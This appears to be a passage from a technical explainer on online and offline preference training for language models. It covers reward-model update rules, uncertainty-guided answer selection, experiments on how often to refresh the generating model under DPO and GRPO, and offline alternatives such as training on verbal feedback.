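All four methods use similar update rules. When the simulator prefers answer $Y$ to answer $Y'$, the reward model's weights $\phi$ move in the direction

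$$\nabla_\phi \ln p_\phi(Y \succ Y' \mid X),$$

which makes that choice more probable. The step is larger when the choice is unexpected. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a 73% chance, the difference between the two rewards gets a push of 0.27. If it gave the answer a 27% chance, the push is 0.73.

The policy's weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\left(p_\phi(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar\theta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

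The first part reinforces an answer that the reward model predicts will win and discourages one that it predicts will lose. The researchers use each pair in both orders, so an answer with a 73% predicted chance of winning gets a signal of 0.23 and the other answer gets −0.23. The second part, summed over the answer's tokens, keeps the policy near an anchor $\bar\theta$, which is a moving average of the policy's own recent weights. This anchor restrains sudden changes but lets the policy move far from its starting point over time, whereas a fixed reference would keep pulling it back.

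In the online method, the policy generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them, chosen at random. After updating the reward model, the researchers train the policy on that pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. They then repeat the policy training on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores. Each simulated choice therefore supports training on many answers that the simulator never compared.

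Online training that updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online training with a reward model.

### Collapse and the affirmative nudge

In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then dropped sharply. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate gave worse final results in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive number $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal:

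$$p_\phi(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

With a nudge of 0.02, for example, the signals of 0.23 and −0.23 become 0.25 and −0.21. Two equally good answers each get a signal of 0.02 instead of zero. The method kept improving with the nudge and didn't need a lower learning rate.

The researchers demonstrate this effect by experiment, but the reason for it is less clear. Too many negative signals can push a policy towards nonsense, and the nudge may counter this by slightly favouring what the policy already writes, which is usually fluent. In the simplest form of policy gradient, a constant added to every reward cancels out on average, but it need not do so here because training concentrates on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers instead of a random sample.

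### Choosing which answers to compare

Uncertainty-guided exploration changes which two of the 16 answers the simulator compares. The reward model has 100 additional small networks, which together increase its number of weights by less than 5%. Each network separately predicts which answer in a pair will win. The method calculates the variance of these predictions for all 120 possible pairs and submits the pair with the largest.

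A choice between two answers is more informative when the networks disagree about the likely winner than when they all predict a close contest. If three networks each give an answer a 50% chance of winning, one more choice would change their predictions little. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but at least two of them must be wrong, so the choice would help correct them. Part of each network keeps its random initial weights throughout training, which preserves some disagreement about answers unlike those already judged.

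In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", so a choice between them would show at most a preference about wording. "positive" and "Neutral" had the most variance.

Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that exploring uncertain answers can fail if the system compares them with the wrong alternatives. Suppose the router chatbot has one good answer and two equally poor ones. An existing method favours the poor answers because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one, but then has customers compare the poor answers with each other. The policy can remain far from the best one for up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$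 is the strength of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. The probability of getting stuck like this is at least 16%.

Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, so the reference point improves as training continues. They prove that this is more efficient in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers. The method of Asghari and colleagues avoids the problem in the example because it measures uncertainty about the exact pair it submits. But it could still waste choices on ranking two bad answers that the policy will soon stop giving.

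### What the tenfold gain includes

With uncertainty-guided exploration, the model needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of offline training on 200,000. Performance is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator chooses the new model's answer over the starting model's.

The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including the selection of informative pairs, and not just from faster updates. The curves for periodic and plain online training also lie above the offline curve, but Asghari and colleagues don't report how much online updates save by themselves. The gap between the offline and plain online curves also reflects more than timing, because the online method uses the affirmative nudge, picks the best and worst of 16 answers, and trains on extra prompts after each batch. The researchers tuned each method separately, which makes the comparison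 fairer but doesn't isolate the effects of these differences.

The online methods need fewer human choices, but they don't necessarily save computation. They generate 32 answers per choice, including those for the extra prompts, while the offline method generates about four. That comes to 640,000 answers for 20,000 online choices, and about 800,000 for 200,000 offline choices. The online methods are a good option if human judgements are the main expense, but less attractive for an operator who already has plenty of ratings and few processors.

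The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, in which a million online choices would match a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and the researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to each method's results. The projected saving is very sensitive to $b$. Halving the remaining distance to a perfect win rate takes 32 times as many choices if $b = 0.2$, but 1,024 times as many if $b = 0.1$. A billion choices is also 5,000 times the size of the largest offline experiment, so the thousandfold figure is a hypothesis about much larger runs.

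The same simulator supplied the training choices and judged the final models, so the results can't show whether the policy exploited the simulator's quirks. The simulator made random errors, but it didn't model periods of unusually poor judgment, hostile users or changing tastes. The experiment is still evidence against limiting online updates to simple models with clean feedback, because the model was large and the choices were noisy. It doesn't show how well the method would handle biases that real users share.

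### How often does the model need refreshing?

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often the copy of the model that writes answers receives the latest weights. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, where a program checked the final answers, and on ordinary requests from the WildChat collection, where a separate reward model scored the responses. Most versions used DPO, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one for mathematics and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one for WildChat requests.

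The first two columns of scores are for models trained on mathematics. The last two are for models trained on ordinary requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
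| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not tested | not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the model every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it after every step. On ordinary requests, training was too unstable at an interval of 100 steps, or about three passes through the 1,000 prompts. An interval of 10 nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored 7.4 points lower on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the two were almost level on Arena-Hard, at 59.4 and 60.1. An interval of five to ten steps therefore seems enough to get most, though perhaps not all, of the benefit on these tasks.

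The researchers used 32 H200 processors for training and 8 for writing answers. With less frequent weight refreshes, the 8 processors could work ahead without waiting, but they didn't measure how much time this saved. DPO also needs less memory than GRPO during training, because it uses two answers per prompt instead of a larger group.

Training on fresh answers didn't prevent other problems. On mathematics, answers were more likely to become very short and less accurate if the researchers left DPO's reference model fixed instead of refreshing it too. On ordinary requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Online training on those requests also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, a case of forgetting. Training on both kinds of task together avoided this and scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

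GRPO seems more sensitive than DPO to the refresh interval. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that the average accuracy of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights fell under GRPO and two related algorithms when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. A correction that identifies which tokens still suit the current policy improved accuracy at every interval. Even with 16 updates per batch, 80–95% of tokens passed this test, so most of each old answer remained usable.

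When a model generates new answers less often, some correction for their age may be essential. In *Sampler Replay* (2026), a small Qwen model wrote enough answers for 64 updates at a time. On number puzzles, two methods succeeded, but only with extra weighting to account for the age of the answers. On school mathematics, only one of these combinations of method and weighting improved the reward. The weighting also shrinks the training steps, so the benefit may come partly from slower learning, which keeps the policy closer to the one that wrote the answers.

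*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the harm to negative updates on answers that the current policy would hardly ever give. Training on old answers also loses useful information because of a limit in GRPO. The method normally limits the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it, usually to a range of 0.8 to 1.2. If a token's probability has risen from 10% to 13%, the ratio is 1.3, and rewarding that token further has no effect. With old answers, many tokens fall outside this range. Widening it to between 0 and 5 restored strong early learning.

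The best interval depends on the system. *RLAX* (2025), which describes large-scale reinforcement learning on Google's TPU processors, compares limits of 16 and 32 on how old the training data can be. With the higher limit, learning per step was no slower in the main experiments, but a model with 3 billion weights and only ten training examples learned more slowly and took longer to level off. The paper recommends short trial runs before a full experiment.

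All these automatic-reward studies measure intervals in training steps, not days. If the router chatbot collects 1,400 ratings a week and uses 64 in each step, a week contains about 22 steps. A weekly release would fall between the intervals of 10 and 100 steps that Lanchantin and colleagues tested. Cursor, which has far more traffic, could take 22 steps in minutes. The comparison is rough because customers' ratings are noisier than a program's checks of mathematical answers.

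### When offline training keeps up

A single batch of answers can provide some of the advantage of online training if the current model writes them. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the model generates a set of answers before training starts, a judge compares them, and the researchers mix the resulting pairs with older data. Fully online DPO would need the judge throughout training, which is expensive if the judge is a person or a large model.

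Collecting data in a single batch is especially attractive when each attempt uses a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies offline DPO to agents for long research tasks. An agent first learns from examples, then makes several attempts at each task. *OffSeeker* pairs the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest-scoring ones, for up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. The agent doesn't have to repeat the tasks during DPO training. Its training data also starts out on-policy, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that answers close to the starting policy work best.

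*Humanline* questions whether the answers have to be fresh at all. It proposes that online training works partly because it weights answers in a way that resembles people's distorted sense of probability. Training selectively on old answers can imitate this effect. With that change, offline versions of several methods matched their online counterparts while running up to six times faster. The experiments included tasks with and without checkable answers.

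Offline training can also learn from written comments without converting them into rewards. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the feedback on an answer before the original request and train the model to produce that answer. In use, they put praise in the same place, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to earn praise. In theory, the probability of an answer $o$ becomes proportional to

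$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x) \times p(\text{praise} \mid x, o).$$

For the router chatbot's answers A and B, multiplying each answer's share of the original data by its earlier approval rate gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B. The trained model therefore chooses B 31% of the time instead of 20%. That is an improvement, but the model still usually chooses A because A was so common in the original data.

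The method therefore adds an online stage, in which the model answers as if it had already received praise and then trains on new feedback. In the router example, a second round of feedback would raise B's share to 45% and a third to 59%. In pilot experiments, the method matched or surpassed online GRPO and an offline method that imitates successful answers.
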